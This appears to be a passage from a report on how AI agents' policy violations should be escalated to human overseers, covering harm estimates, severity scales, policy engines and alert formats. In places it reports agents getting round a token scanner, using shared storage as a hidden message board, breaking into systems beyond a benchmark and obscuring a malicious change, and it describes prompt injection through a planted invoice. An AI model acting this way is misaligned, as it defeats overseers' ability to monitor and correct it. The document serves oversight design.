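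Their scheme counts a change as exactly restorable only if there is a full record of the previous state, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The 200 records fail the last requirement. It would be worth asking the conversion service to delete its copy, but the disclosure would still be R4 because the service's staff or systems have already read the records, and nobody can undo that. A payment is harder to classify because the company may be able to cancel it while it is still in the queue, but recovering the money once it has arrived depends on the bank or the recipient.

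Draft ratings, made with AI assistance, cover 536 tools available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these tools, 62.1% were rated R0 and 21.5% were rated R4. More than half of the 203 tools that can change or disclose something were rated R4. The ratings seem unreliable. When Sufi reviewed a selection of 148, again with AI suggestions, only 75 stayed the same and 67 became more severe.

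Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a far lower figure. Claude judged that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents appeared irreversible. Claude saw each call in isolation, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where actions are often easy to undo. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted what agents did, while Waghmare and Sufi counted what their tools would let them do. Reachable harm depends on what the tools allow, since an agent that has only ever read the supplier table can still empty it if its credential permits that.

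A reversible action may not stay reversible. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all four trials. Merging the versions preserved that work, but when both writers had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. Deleting a database table that the agent had created returned the database to its exact earlier state, but also destroyed a row that someone had added since. An alert that describes a change as reversible should therefore give the time of the saved copy and mention any later edits.

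Undoing one problem can also bring back another. *Design for Recovery* (Joyner, McCune and colleagues) warns that rolling back an unstable software release may reintroduce security vulnerabilities. Some systems plan their recovery in advance. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which plans a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the work fails. If such a plan exists, the alert could link to it so the overseer doesn't have to devise one.

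### Why the estimate is often wrong

Most organisations don't have a complete inventory of what their agents can reach. Goldberg and colleagues gave two coding agents read-only access to a company's real cloud environment and asked them 28 security questions, including several about blast radius. In one task, Claude Code sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 storage buckets (containers for files) and reported that none had an access policy, but 65 buckets had a rule granting read access to any identity. The agent disclosed how few buckets it had checked in the answer's metadata, not next to the claim.

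Employees of a company that sells one of the competing products ran the test, and their product did best. Even that product found only about 55% of what the three systems found together, weighted by importance. An estimate of reachable harm should include how much of the environment it covers, since "no other exposure found" means very little after a search of 40 buckets out of 5,000. Underestimating the harm is worse than overestimating it because it draws attention away from the agent that could do the most damage.

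Assessing the impact quickly is also difficult. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten of the IT leaders were confident of rooting out a rogue agent, but only 26% believed they could work out its impact within minutes. An organisation that starts the inventory when the alert arrives will probably finish it too late to help the overseer.

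But an inventory made in advance goes out of date. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all programs that connect agents to tools through MCP automatically enable new tools while running. If a remote service adds a tool for deleting code repositories, the agent gains it without anyone's approval. The alert should give the time of the blast radius estimate, and the system should redo the estimate whenever the agent's tools or credentials change.

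Harm to outsiders is the hardest part to see. The company's logs may show that 200 records went to the conversion service, but not what happened to them next. If a fraudster gets the bank details and uses them to send convincing fake invoices to a supplier's other customers, the company may never find out. The harm to suppliers could therefore be nothing, or much worse than you would expect from the number of records sent.

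### A range instead of a score

It is tempting to combine all this into one number. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows a formula from bank lending, where expected loss is the chance of default times the share lost times the amount exposed. For agents, it becomes

$$EH \approx PHA \cdot SGH \cdot BR,$$

the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times the blast radius. Keeping the three factors separate is sensible, and the formula may help a company compare many agents. It works badly in an alert. A 1% chance of leaking 12,400 records comes to 124 expected records, which looks less serious than the 200 that have certainly gone. The overseer has to deal with both, in different ways, and can't recover either from the product.

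A range is more useful if the alert states its assumptions. The low end can cover confirmed access, and the high end can add whatever the inventory couldn't rule out. For the invoice agent, the low end is 12,400 records and 50,000 euros a day. The high end includes the entire next payment run, because nobody has checked whether the agent can edit bank details. Unlike a score of 9 out of 10, this range shows the overseer which fact to check, and checking it may take two minutes.

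### When every agent has too much access

A serious objection to including reachable harm in an alert is that most identities have far more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excessive privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. If agents have similar excess access, reachable harm will be enormous in nearly every alert, and overseers will learn to ignore it.

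The objection is right that reachable harm is a poor measure of how serious a particular violation is. If the invoice agent saves a report in the wrong folder, it can still reach the same 12,400 records and payment system as the day before. The figure is more useful for deciding on containment, such as which credential to suspend and which tools to close. Realised and attempted harm should determine how urgently a person has to look, so the misplaced report can wait until morning, but someone should probably look at the 200 leaked records sooner.

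This reply mostly works, but it depends on the system containing the agent quickly and without a person. Suppose the agent searches for spare credentials and the engine blocks the search. Realised harm is zero, and attempted harm may look small. If the system can suspend the agent's access automatically, the overseer can investigate later. If it can't, perhaps because the morning's payments depend on the same credential, the agent keeps its full access while the alert waits in a queue. Reachable harm then has to count towards urgency as well.

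An alert should also account for violations that extend the agent's reach. In an announcement covered by Help Net Security, Sysdig calls reading a credential for a test environment noise, but calls reading the key that administers the live system an incident. In both cases the agent reads one short string and hasn't damaged anything yet. An alert can show the difference by giving the harm the agent could do before and after the read. If the two figures are the same, the potential harm comes from how the company set up the agent, and the fix is to change the agent's permissions.

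## Which violations should reach a person

A violation's severity is the rank that determines how fast an organisation escalates it and to whom. For example, reading a live system's key and reading a test environment's key differ in severity.

Organisations need to rank violations because people can't review everything their agents do. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats human attention as a scarce resource that a supervisor has to divide among many agents. An escalation policy therefore has to weigh the demand on a person's attention and the delay to the agent's work against the risk of letting the agent continue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sending a person anything high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. These criteria are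 a sensible start, but every email that a customer service agent sends is external and irreversible, so organisations also need a way to distinguish serious problems from minor ones.

### What makes a violation severe

Whether a violation should reach a person depends most obviously on how much harm it did or attempted. Reversibility matters too, though mostly when the harm is large. An email to the wrong colleague can't be unsent, but it may do no damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that irreversible actions, including sending emails, should always need approval, which is too blunt as a rule for alerts. Waiting for a person can also be dangerous. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design for a policy engine, gives the example of an agent at a gas terminal. The agent may stop a transfer by itself when a validated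 sensor shows a leak, but it needs a supervisor's approval to restart the transfer. Waiting for approval only delays the restart, but it could be disastrous during a leak.

The organisation also has to consider how likely the violation is to be real, which is usually clearer when a fixed rule matches than when a model flags the action. Low confidence should make an alert less urgent, but a small chance of a disaster can still justify a phone call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends more scrutiny for actions an agent hasn't taken before in the same context. Estimates of their risk are less reliable because nobody knows how similar actions turned out, though new actions aren't necessarily more harmful.

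Signs of persistence or concealment should raise a violation's severity even if the harm stays the same. An agent that switches to a permitted route after a denial is behaving normally. An agent that tries to get the same forbidden result another way will probably try again. If it disguises the second attempt, as OpenAI's model did when it split up a token to get past a scanner, the overseer also has less reason to trust the rest of the record.

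The last input is whether a person can still change the outcome. Suppose an agent has permanently deleted a file that had no backup, and then stopped. Someone needs to find out, but waking them at 3 a.m. won't bring the file back. If the agent is still deleting files, waking someone might save the rest.

These inputs could lead to a four-level scale like this one.

| Level | What happens | Example |
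|---|---|---|
| Record only | The system keeps a record and alerts nobody | An agent tries to save a report outside its project folder. The engine blocks the call, and the agent saves the report in the right place. |
| Daily review | Somebody reads the day's cases together | An agent saves a report in a folder that the whole department can read. The report contains nothing sensitive, and anyone can move it. |
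| Prompt review | An overseer looks within a few hours | After a login error, an agent searches for other people's credentials. The engine blocks the search, and the system suspends the agent's access. |
| Immediate page | The system calls the overseer on duty, at any hour | The invoice agent has sent out 200 supplier records and still has access to the tool it used. |

Containment affects how urgently a person needs to see a violation. If the system automatically revokes the invoice agent's credential, the leak can't grow, and the case can probably wait a few hours. If the agent that searched for credentials keeps its access, someone should get a call.

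### A threshold in numbers

A short calculation can make the decision less arbitrary. The formula and figures below are only an illustration and don't come from a published standard or a study. The organisation escalates a violation when

$$p \times H \times e > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the violation is real, $H$ is the harm that is still avoidable, $e$ is the chance that a person who gets the alert prevents that harm, and $c$ is the cost of interrupting them.

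Suppose a reviewing model flags a transfer, and 3% of its flags are real. An overseer would prevent the harm half the time, and each interruption costs 50 euros. If the possible harm is 100,000 euros, the expected saving from escalating is 0.03 × 100,000 × 0.5 = 1,500 euros, so the organisation should escalate. If the possible harm is 1,000 euros, the expected saving is 15 euros, which is less than the cost of the interruption, so it shouldn't. With these figures, alerts are worth sending when the possible harm is above about 3,333 euros, even though 97 out of 100 would be false.

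The same reasoning can help to choose between waking somebody and waiting until morning. Waiting makes the interruption cheaper but may reduce the chance of preventing the harm, so a page is worthwhile when

$$p \times H \times (e_{\text{now}} - e_{\text{later}}) > c_{\text{now}} - c_{\text{later}}.$$

Suppose waking the overseer costs 200 euros more than a review in the morning. In the 100,000-euro case, if waiting until morning cuts the chance of preventing the harm from 0.5 to 0.1, the page is worth 1,200 euros and should be sent at night. If an automatic hold keeps the chance at 0.45 until morning, the page is worth 150 euros, which is less than the added cost, so the review can wait.

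The formula's biggest omission is harm that can't be priced. A company can roughly estimate the cost of a lost database, but not of a patient's leaked diagnosis or a worker's injury. If it invents a figure, a low enough $p$ will make that figure negligible. It would be better to list such harms in advance and send every credible case to a person, regardless of the formula's result.

Another problem is that this formula gives the hundredth interruption of the day the same weight as the first. In practice, attention runs short, so as the volume rises, each alert is more disruptive and the overseer is less likely to handle it well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This seems better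 than quietly raising the threshold, which would shorten the queue by hiding violations the organisation had already decided were worth reviewing.

The inputs will also be guesses at first. Kaptein and colleagues point out that turning an engine's scores into real probabilities requires many records of agents' work in which people have marked the violations, and that not enough of these records exist yet. Reviewers also disagree about what is risky, so their marks would be unreliable. And a harmless violation may reveal a faulty rule that would cause trouble for years, which is a good reason to review it even if it scores close to zero.

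Scoring each violation separately also creates a loophole. An agent could do 100,000 euros of harm in a hundred transfers of 1,000 euros each, and no one would be alerted because each transfer would score only 15 euros.

### What sets off an alert

To close that loophole, the system has to check more than one action at a time. Some triggers apply to a single action, while others cover a whole session or behaviour that builds up over many steps and agents.

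Fixed rules on single actions are fast and predictable, and they can stop an action before it happens. Cheng and colleagues divide policies into hard rules, where a violation always leads to a block or an escalation, and soft rules, where it produces a warning for the system to weigh along with the context. In their examples, a hard rule sends any payment above a set limit to a person. Saving a file outside the approved directories breaks a soft rule, and a model helps to judge it. But fixed rules can be crude. Another of their hard rules escalates any search containing credential or financial keywords, which would probably include most of an invoice agent's searches.

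A model that reads a whole session can detect when ten calls that each look harmless add up to something the user never asked for. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI built such a monitor with GPT-5.4 Thinking to watch its own coding agents. It examines their tool use and reasoning after a session ends, assigns a category and severity level within 30 minutes, and alerts staff to suspicious cases. By then it is too late to stop the agent's actions in that session. In the formula, $e$ is close to zero for a file the agent has already sent, but it may still be high for a credential that somebody can revoke.

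A model may also give different verdicts on the same session. Kaptein and colleagues therefore require a policy to return the same score whenever it gets the same inputs, so an auditor can check the decision later. They treat a model's verdict as a step in the agent's history, where policies can use it as an input.

That history is central to their policy function, $\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma)$. The function scores an action $s^*$ proposed by agent $A$, given the path $P_i$ of steps the agent has completed and the engine's shared record $\Sigma$ of all the organisation's agents.

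A path can contain thousands of steps, so the engine keeps a short running summary instead of rereading everything before each call. The summary might include the most sensitive data the agent has touched, whether anybody has approved an action, and the number of steps. In one example, the score is the number of steps divided by a set maximum, capped at 1. If the maximum is 200, an agent that has taken 150 steps scores 0.75.

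The shared record $\Sigma$ is useful when no single agent has broken a rule. Suppose a financial company has to keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads deal data and then asks a trading agent for help. Each agent is allowed to do what it did, but together they may have crossed the barrier between advisers and traders. A policy that uses $\Sigma$ can return 1 when an agent that has accessed data on one side tries to interact with the other side.

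The engine combines the policies' scores and compares the result with two thresholds that the organisation chooses. Between them, it pauses the agent and may give it a hint, ask for approval or alert somebody. Above the upper threshold, it blocks the action, ends the task and escalates the incident. Since every block goes to a person, the upper threshold has to be high enough that an agent trying the wrong folder once doesn't reach it.

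Such policies need careful wording. Another example policy returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and no human approval appears in its path. Under a literal reading, one approval early in the task would satisfy this policy for every later external action.

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments but describe an engine from Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work. Its shared record can lag when many agents act at once, so the engine could miss a violation. That would be a serious weakness in a case like OpenAI's, where about 1,200 agents used the same message board.

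Raghav and colleagues propose two concrete rules for accumulated behaviour. Their aggregate rule targets shared storage that has turned into a communication channel. It holds an agent's write to a store until a security officer approves it if more than five different users or agents have written to the store in the past 24 hours, some have read what others wrote, and the store's declared purpose isn't collaboration.

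This seems to fit the package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, but it would also fit many ordinary caches, which exist so that one program can reuse what another has saved. An organisation would probably have to exempt most of its caches to keep the number of alerts down, and a package store might well be one of them.

Their persistence rule applies to an agent that has failed more than 12 times in a row, used more than 2 million tokens on reasoning, and probed outside its permitted scope at least once. The engine then holds the agent's next action, whatever it is, until someone responsible for research oversight approves it. All three conditions must be met, so an agent that started probing another company's servers after two failures wouldn't trigger the rule.

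Both rules depend on running counts, so the alert should include those counts. "14 failures in a row, 2.3 million tokens, 3 attempts to reach systems outside the task" is much more helpful than "Persistence limit exceeded".

Raghav and colleagues, who all work for SuperAgentX AI, tested the core of their engine. It made the expected decision in all nine basic cases and was 94.1% accurate on a benchmark of 1,400 business scenarios. These results don't cover the aggregate and persistence rules, which appear in an appendix of proposed extensions that the researchers don't claim anyone has built or validated. The limits of five writers, 12 failures and 2 million tokens are illustrations, and an organisation would need to test them on its own records before using them.

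### Hard cases

Suppose an agent tries to delete a company's customer database, and the engine blocks the call. The blocked call can't do any harm, but recording it isn't enough, because the agent may have another way to reach the database. If losing the database would cost 5 million euros and there is a 2% chance that the agent finds another route, the expected harm is 100,000 euros. With $p$ close to 1 and $e$ at 0.5, an alert is worth about 50,000 euros. Somebody should look promptly, or immediately if the agent is still running with the same access. This holds even if the agent merely confused the live database with a test copy, because another agent could make the same mistake through a tool that no policy covers.

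Fifty trivial denials in a row should lead to one alert at most. If the agent asked for the same harmless file every time, the likely cause is a wrong address or a bad rule. Daily review is enough, though the system should stop the agent in the meantime because it is wasting money. If the agent asked for fifty different files, it may be looking for a gap in the rules, and a person should review the denials promptly.

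Anthropic's limit of three consecutive denials would stop the agent long before its fiftieth attempt. The persistence rule from Raghav and colleagues might not stop it at all, because if each attempt takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, fifty attempts use 100,000 tokens, a twentieth of what the rule requires.

Sometimes an agent notices that it has broken a rule, stops and reports it. Suppose it has emailed salary data to the wrong mailing list. The report leaves little doubt that the violation is real, and it is a good sign for what the agent will do next, but the data is still in the recipients' inboxes. A person should review the case promptly, since somebody may be able to remove the message before many people open it. If the agent stopped before sending anything, daily review would be enough. Either way, a person should check that the agent did stop and whether it tried to clean up, because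 an agent that deletes the sent message may also have deleted the easiest record of who received it.

Authorised security work is difficult to monitor because testers and attackers do many of the same things. Snowflake's system found potentially risky activity for every one of the company's testers until it took their permissions into account. But switching off alerts for everything labelled "security test" would be a mistake, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to exploit software flaws as part of a benchmark and went on to break into Hugging Face.

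An agent's permission to attempt break-ins should list the targets, methods and dates, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. Attempts within those limits only need to be logged. If an attack goes outside them, the overseer should get an immediate page, because the agent already has the tools and instructions to do damage.

### Should the agent decide when to escalate?

An agent can also escalate a decision itself. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes agents that suspend their work and hand the decision to a person if a rule forbids the action outright, if the action is irreversible, or if they can't tell whether it is allowed. The agent sends the person a message with the intended action, the rules that led to the escalation, and its reasoning about whether the action is allowed.

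*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead gives the decision to an engine. The engine suspends the agent, sends the matter to a higher authority and lets the agent continue only after a response. That authority can be a person, an agent with more permissions or an automated workflow, so an organisation that wants a person involved has to specify that.

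The best argument for letting agents escalate is that they may have information the engine lacks. If a manager asks an agent to "clean up the old accounts", the agent may recognise that this could mean archiving or deleting them. The engine receives only a request to delete 300 accounts, which the manager has permission to do. Foster also suggests that agents may need to reason about when to escalate.

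But this fails in some of the cases that matter most. An agent following a planted instruction may see nothing wrong with it, and an agent hiding something has a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's model wrote that it was working around the token scanner, and did it anyway. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent chooses whether to consult the policy engine, and enforced if every action must pass through the engine before it can run. They argue that only enforced compliance gives verifiable guarantees. Foster reaches a similar conclusion about safety limits. Checking every plan an agent might come up with may be impossible, so he would enforce the important limits in a smaller, trusted mechanism outside the agent.

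An engine can check for actions that are prohibited outright, and for irreversible ones if somebody has classified the tools. It can't tell when an agent is unsure what its instructions mean, so it makes sense to have the engine enforce the clear rules and to give the agent an easy way to ask questions. Most of these questions should go to the user who gave the task, because the user knows what they meant and the overseer has other alerts to deal with.

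An agent's report of a possible violation can be a reason to raise the severity, but the lack of a report shouldn't be a reason to lower it, since an agent under an attacker's control probably wouldn't report the violation.

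## Published alert formats and a complete example

Several published formats cover some of the information a person needs to act on an alert. Of these, the Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM), which pauses an agent until a person decides, has the most fields.

### The HEM request

In version 07 of Sato's HEM draft, from September 2026, the request starts with identifiers for the escalation, the agent's session and the object the agent wants to change, such as a booking. Another identifier is for the agent's mandate, a signed token that ties its authority to that object.

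The trigger class gives the reason for the pause. Sato defines ten classes, including a policy that sends the action to a person, the agent's own uncertainty, a conflict between two countries' laws, and a budget that has run out. If a policy caused the pause, the request must also contain an identifier for the policy's rationale. The overseer has to use the identifier to look up the rationale, which is an inconvenient extra step when an alert arrives at night.

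The request next lists the agent's goal, its type of reasoning, its confidence as a number, and the action it requested. The agent supplies all of these in a declaration, so this part of the request is only as reliable as the agent. The request then gives the object's current state and the actions the agent could take if the overseer approved. It also includes a summary of the agent's trust score, an ordered list of people to contact, the number of seconds each has to answer, and a digital signature.

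The invoice agent's overseer would learn from such a request that a policy had stopped an upload, but not necessarily that 200 records had already left the company. HEM's base request has no general required field for blast radius. If the request offers the overseer several options, each must be marked reversible or irreversible. There is also an optional list of affected objects for when an agent comes across evidence of a crime or grave harm. A company could add the missing figures to an open-ended metadata field, but other companies' software couldn't interpret them.

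The exact tool call has no obvious place either. Sato writes that the request holds the action's arguments and target, but the base structure has no separate fields for them, so they would have to go in the trigger's details.

The signature covers every other field, so any change on the way to the overseer can be detected. The overseer also signs the decision, but that signature covers only the escalation's identifier, the overseer's identity, the decision and the time. To prove that somebody approved a particular upload, an auditor has to check both signatures and match the request to the upload. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another draft, has the approver sign the exact action, which seems simpler.

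HEM is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Sato submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. This version expires in March 2027. The text is still rough. Version 05 accidentally omitted the whole base request, and version 06 restored it. Version 07 introduces "four optional fields" but lists seven, one of which is required. HEM is a useful checklist, but a company shouldn't expect other software to support it.

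### Confirmation and review requests

CHEQ, a draft on human confirmation by Rosenberg and colleagues, has a much shorter message. In its example, an agent asks an airline's server to book a flight. If the airline's settings require a person to confirm the booking, the server holds it and sends back a set of web addresses. The user's app opens a confirmation page on a trusted server, which gets the details directly from the airline. The user accepts or rejects the booking there, and the agent later collects the result.

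Sato describes CHEQ confirmation as the agent's choice, but in this example the airline decides which bookings need it. The agent's language model doesn't write any of the confirmation page, so it can't misstate what the user is approving.

The CHEQ object contains the operation, the date, and each parameter with its exact value. In the example, the operation is booking an overnight flight from Newark to Madrid for $1,200. The airline adds a plain-language description, "the overnight flight from EWR to MAD", and signs it along with the values because the description may influence the user's decision. Signing the description is a good precedent for alerts, since the overseer may read only that part.

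CHEQ can also keep personal data away from the agent. For example, to transfer money, the agent calls a bank's "transfer funds" tool without any details, and the user enters the account numbers on the bank's own page. The agent receives only confirmation that the transfer went through. The draft's sections on detailed syntax are still placeholders.

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of AWS's Agentic AI Lens guidance on designing agent systems, sorts actions into three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and run without human involvement. Notify actions are medium-risk and go ahead while an operator is told about them. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and wait for a person to approve them. The review request for an approve action should include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment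 and the execution history.

The impact assessment is the closest thing to a blast radius in any of these formats, though AWS doesn't specify what it should contain. The bigger problem is that AWS recommends automatically filtering out policy violations before reviewers see them, so that people spend their time on ambiguous cases. That makes sense for approval requests, but if everything sent to people went through this filter, nobody would hear about the invoice agent's upload, because it clearly broke a rule. A company that follows this guidance needs a separate route for alerts.

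AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that reviewers who see only the proposed action can't review it properly. According to the same guidance, the built-in confirmation in Amazon Bedrock Agents returns only the function's name and parameter values, so the developer has to supply the rest of the context.

### Security logs

General-purpose log formats are also starting to cover agents. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared vocabulary that lets security tools read each other's logs. According to AWS, version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, introduced a profile for AI operations. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile* describes how the profile extends existing events with a description of the model and the context of the exchange, such as the protocol and session. The profile applies to events about API calls, data stores and processes.

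| Content | HEM request | CHEQ object | AWS review request | OCSF's AI profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted action | Present, as the agent declared it | Present, with exact values | Present, as a description | Absent, but the underlying event covers it |
| Violated policy | An identifier for the rationale, if a policy caused the pause | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Agent's state | Session, goal, confidence and trust score | Absent | Reasoning and execution history | Model and session |
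| Blast radius | No general field | Absent | Impact assessment | Absent |
| Recipients | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Deadline | Present | Absent | Absent, though the workflow sets one | Absent |
| Signature | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |

The underlying OCSF event has fields beyond those the profile adds. Anomali's *OCSF Application Activity Schema* includes a required field for the action a security control took, where a policy engine could record a block. *AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, maps an agent's tool calls to OCSF's API activity event. Microsoft has a table for agent events in Sentinel, its security monitoring product.

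OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, covers the agent's steps in more detail. It can record when an application creates or calls an agent and when the agent runs a tool. But its conventions for recording these steps were still in development in May 2026 (Greptime, 2026), and they change often. In version 1.37, for example, the field "gen_ai.system" became "gen_ai.provider.name". An alerting rule that searches for the old name would find nothing in newer records, which could be mistaken for an absence of violations.

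These formats are for storing and searching events. They can supply many of the facts in an alert, but somebody still has to decide which facts the overseer needs first.

### A complete alert for the invoice agent

The following example uses the invented invoice case, with some added details. The alert goes out at 02:15, a minute after the policy engine holds the upload. It begins with a summary:

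> **Supplier bank details have left the company, and the agent can send more**
>
> **What happened:** At 02:06 the invoice agent sent 200 supplier records, with bank details, to an outside file-conversion service. No policy covers the tool it used. At 02:14 it tried to upload all 12,400 records to the same service, and the policy engine held the upload.
>
> **What is contained:** Only the upload is contained. The agent is still running, and its credential still gives access to the supplier database, the uncovered tool and the payment system, where it can pay out up to 50,000 euros a day.
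>
> **Decision needed by 02:30:** Should the system revoke the credential? Revoking it would cut off access to all three, but supplier payments due at 07:00 would be late. If no one answers, the system will revoke it at 02:30.
>
> **Not known:** Can the agent change suppliers' bank details? Why did it choose this service?

The summary is about 150 words long, so at 200 words a minute it takes 45 seconds to read. The structured record follows:

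| Field | Entry | Status and source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted call | File upload, tool version 3.2, at 02:14:09. Supplier table, all columns, 12,400 rows, to the conversion service. | Observed: policy engine |
| Outcome | On hold. No data left the company through this call. | Observed: policy engine and network gateway |
| Violated policy | Export rule 31, version 7: "Send supplier bank details only to destinations on the approved list." Purpose: to prevent payment fraud. The service is not on the list. | Observed: fixed rule in the policy engine |
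| Earlier transfer | 200 rows from the same table to the same service at 02:06, through the support-ticket tool. | Observed: network gateway |
| Task | "Reconcile today's supplier invoices", from the nightly schedule at 01:30. | Observed: scheduler |
| Agent | Invoice agent, with its exact model and version. Running under its own credential, with no earlier denials. | Observed: credential system and policy engine |
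| Recent steps | The import failed at 01:52. At 01:58 the agent opened a supplier's invoice that contains the service's address. The address appears nowhere earlier in the run. | Observed: tool-call log |
| Likely source of the address | The supplier's invoice. | Inferred: from the order of the steps |
| Possible attack | Somebody may have planted the address in the invoice. | Unknown: a person needs to read the invoice |
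| Agent's explanation | "The file is damaged and the service can repair it." | Observed that the agent wrote this. Unknown whether it is true |
| Realised harm | The service has the bank details of 200 suppliers. Nobody can undo the disclosure. | Observed: network gateway. Unknown what the service did with them |
| Attempted harm | Disclosure of 12,200 more suppliers' bank details. | Inferred: both transfers used the same table |
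| Reachable harm, low end | All 12,400 records, and payments of up to 50,000 euros a day. | Inferred: from the credential's permissions in three systems at 02:14 |
| Reachable harm, high end | The finance team's entire 10:00 payment run, if the agent can change bank details. | Unknown: checking the database permission takes about two minutes |
| Other agents | Others may have opened the same invoice. | Unknown: the search is still running |

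The record also needs the alert's identifier and version, the list of recipients, a signature, and links to the full call and logs.

"Observed" means that a system outside the agent recorded the fact. An inferred entry includes the evidence behind it, so the overseer can disagree. An unknown entry includes the check that would settle it, if there is one. The agent's explanation needs two labels because the company knows that the agent wrote it but not whether it is true. HEM similarly grades suspected legal violations as suspicious, probable or evident, but has no such labels for the rest of the request.

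The summary puts the leak before the held upload, even though the upload set off the alert. An overseer who reads "upload held" first might reasonably decide that the alert can wait. No policy flagged the leak, so the alerting system has to find it by searching the gateway's log for earlier transfers to the same destination.

The summary requests only one decision from the overseer, about the credential, because the credential is dangerous now. The overseer will also have to decide about the upload, but it can stay on hold until morning. Most of the unknowns can be left in the record, but the question about bank details belongs in the summary because somebody has to answer it before the 10:00 payment run.

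The record starts with the action and the rule, so the overseer can quickly check whether the engine made a mistake. The agent's state comes next because it helps explain the action. The agent's own explanation comes after the evidence from other systems. The harm comes last, although the summary already gives the most important figures.

If the search finds a second agent at 02:20, the overseer should get version 2 of the same alert, with the change at the top. Similarly, when another trigger fires in HEM for an object that already has a pending request, the engine adds the new details to that request and resends it instead of opening a second one.

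### Brevity, completeness and privacy

Sato forbids the services that deliver a HEM request to modify, redact or summarise it. The engine may not leave out a required field either, even if the overseer supposedly already knows its contents. In the invoice case, for example, if a chat service cut the alert after 50 words, the overseer would never learn that the agent could still make payments.

But a tired person can't be expected to study 15 rows before deciding anything. Alerts that reach more people also have more reason to leave out personal data, and privacy law may require it. Sato accepts the point about privacy, and under the draft's rules a notification must not contain personally identifiable information beyond what the overseer needs for an informed decision. The engine must filter the agent's stated goal, and the message must not include the agent's full declaration.

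These rules are compatible because they apply to different components. The engine removes unnecessary personal data before it signs the request, and the delivery services must then pass on the signed request unchanged. So a company that wants to shorten an alert has to do it in the engine.

This leads to a layered alert like the one above, in which the engine writes the summary and the record together and signs both. An app can receive the whole request and show the summary first. A text message is harder to reconcile with HEM, because sending only the summary looks very much like the shortening that Sato forbids. A company that needs text messages could use them only to tell people to open the app, so that nobody decides from an incomplete alert.

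AWS recommends a similar arrangement for approval requests. The system stores the full context before it sends the notification, highlights the main factors in the decision, and lets reviewers open the rest in the interface where they approve or deny the action. For reviewers without access to that interface, AWS suggests temporary links. A login is safer for the supplier records, because anyone who gets hold of a link can use it until it expires. The link may also have expired by the time an overseer wakes up and tries to open it.

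The layers can also have different readers. The overseer needs to know that 200 suppliers are affected, but not which ones. The person who contacts them in the morning needs their names. Probably nobody handling the alert needs their account numbers. A restricted file with its own access log can hold the names.

Keeping the record unalterable also conflicts with any right people may have to get their personal data erased. Sato notes this problem and leaves it to a separate specification that covers cryptographic erasure, in which the company encrypts the data and later destroys the key. The record stays intact, but nobody can read the personal data in it.

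### When the summary misleads

The main risk of a layered alert is that the overseer reads only the summary, and the summary is wrong. This risk is greater if a language model writes the summary. In METR's investigation, a language model's write-up obscured a malicious code change.

An attacker could also manipulate the summary by planting instructions in the supplier's invoice. A model that reads the invoice to write the summary may follow them and describe the transfer as routine file repair. AWS recommends that fixed rules have the final say over models that rate an action's risk, because a model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request could be manipulated into giving a low rating. This argument applies equally to a model that writes summaries.

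Sato worries that an agent might manipulate the overseer through the request itself. When a HEM request offers several options, it must describe the consequences of each in neutral language. "This action will delete the booking record" is acceptable, but adding "unfortunately" is not. The engine must check the agent's descriptions and substitute its own for any that use loaded wording. It must list the options in random or alphabetical order by default, and can mark at most one as recommended.

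These precautions are sensible, but omissions are probably a bigger danger than loaded wording. "The policy engine held an upload to an outside service" is neutral and true, so a check for adjectives would pass it, but it would still mislead the overseer because it omits the 200 records.

A fixed template is a better defence. Nearly every sentence in the sample summary could come from one, with software filling in the times, amounts and systems from the record. The template should always include fields for harm already done and access still open, and it should print "unknown" when the record lacks the information, so that the overseer can see what is missing.

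Templates work less well for unusual cases. For example, no one would have written a template in advance for 1,200 agents using a package store as a message board. A model may have to draft part of the summary in such cases, but each sentence should link to the entries that support it, and software can check that the numbers match. The alert should label this text as model-written and place it below the template's account of harm and access. These measures still wouldn't catch a sentence that links to the right entry but misinterprets it, so a person should read the record before making any decision that is hard to reverse.

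The signed alert should include the summary exactly as the overseer saw it. If the overseer makes a bad decision, investigators can then find out whether the summary caused it.

### Whether more context improves decisions

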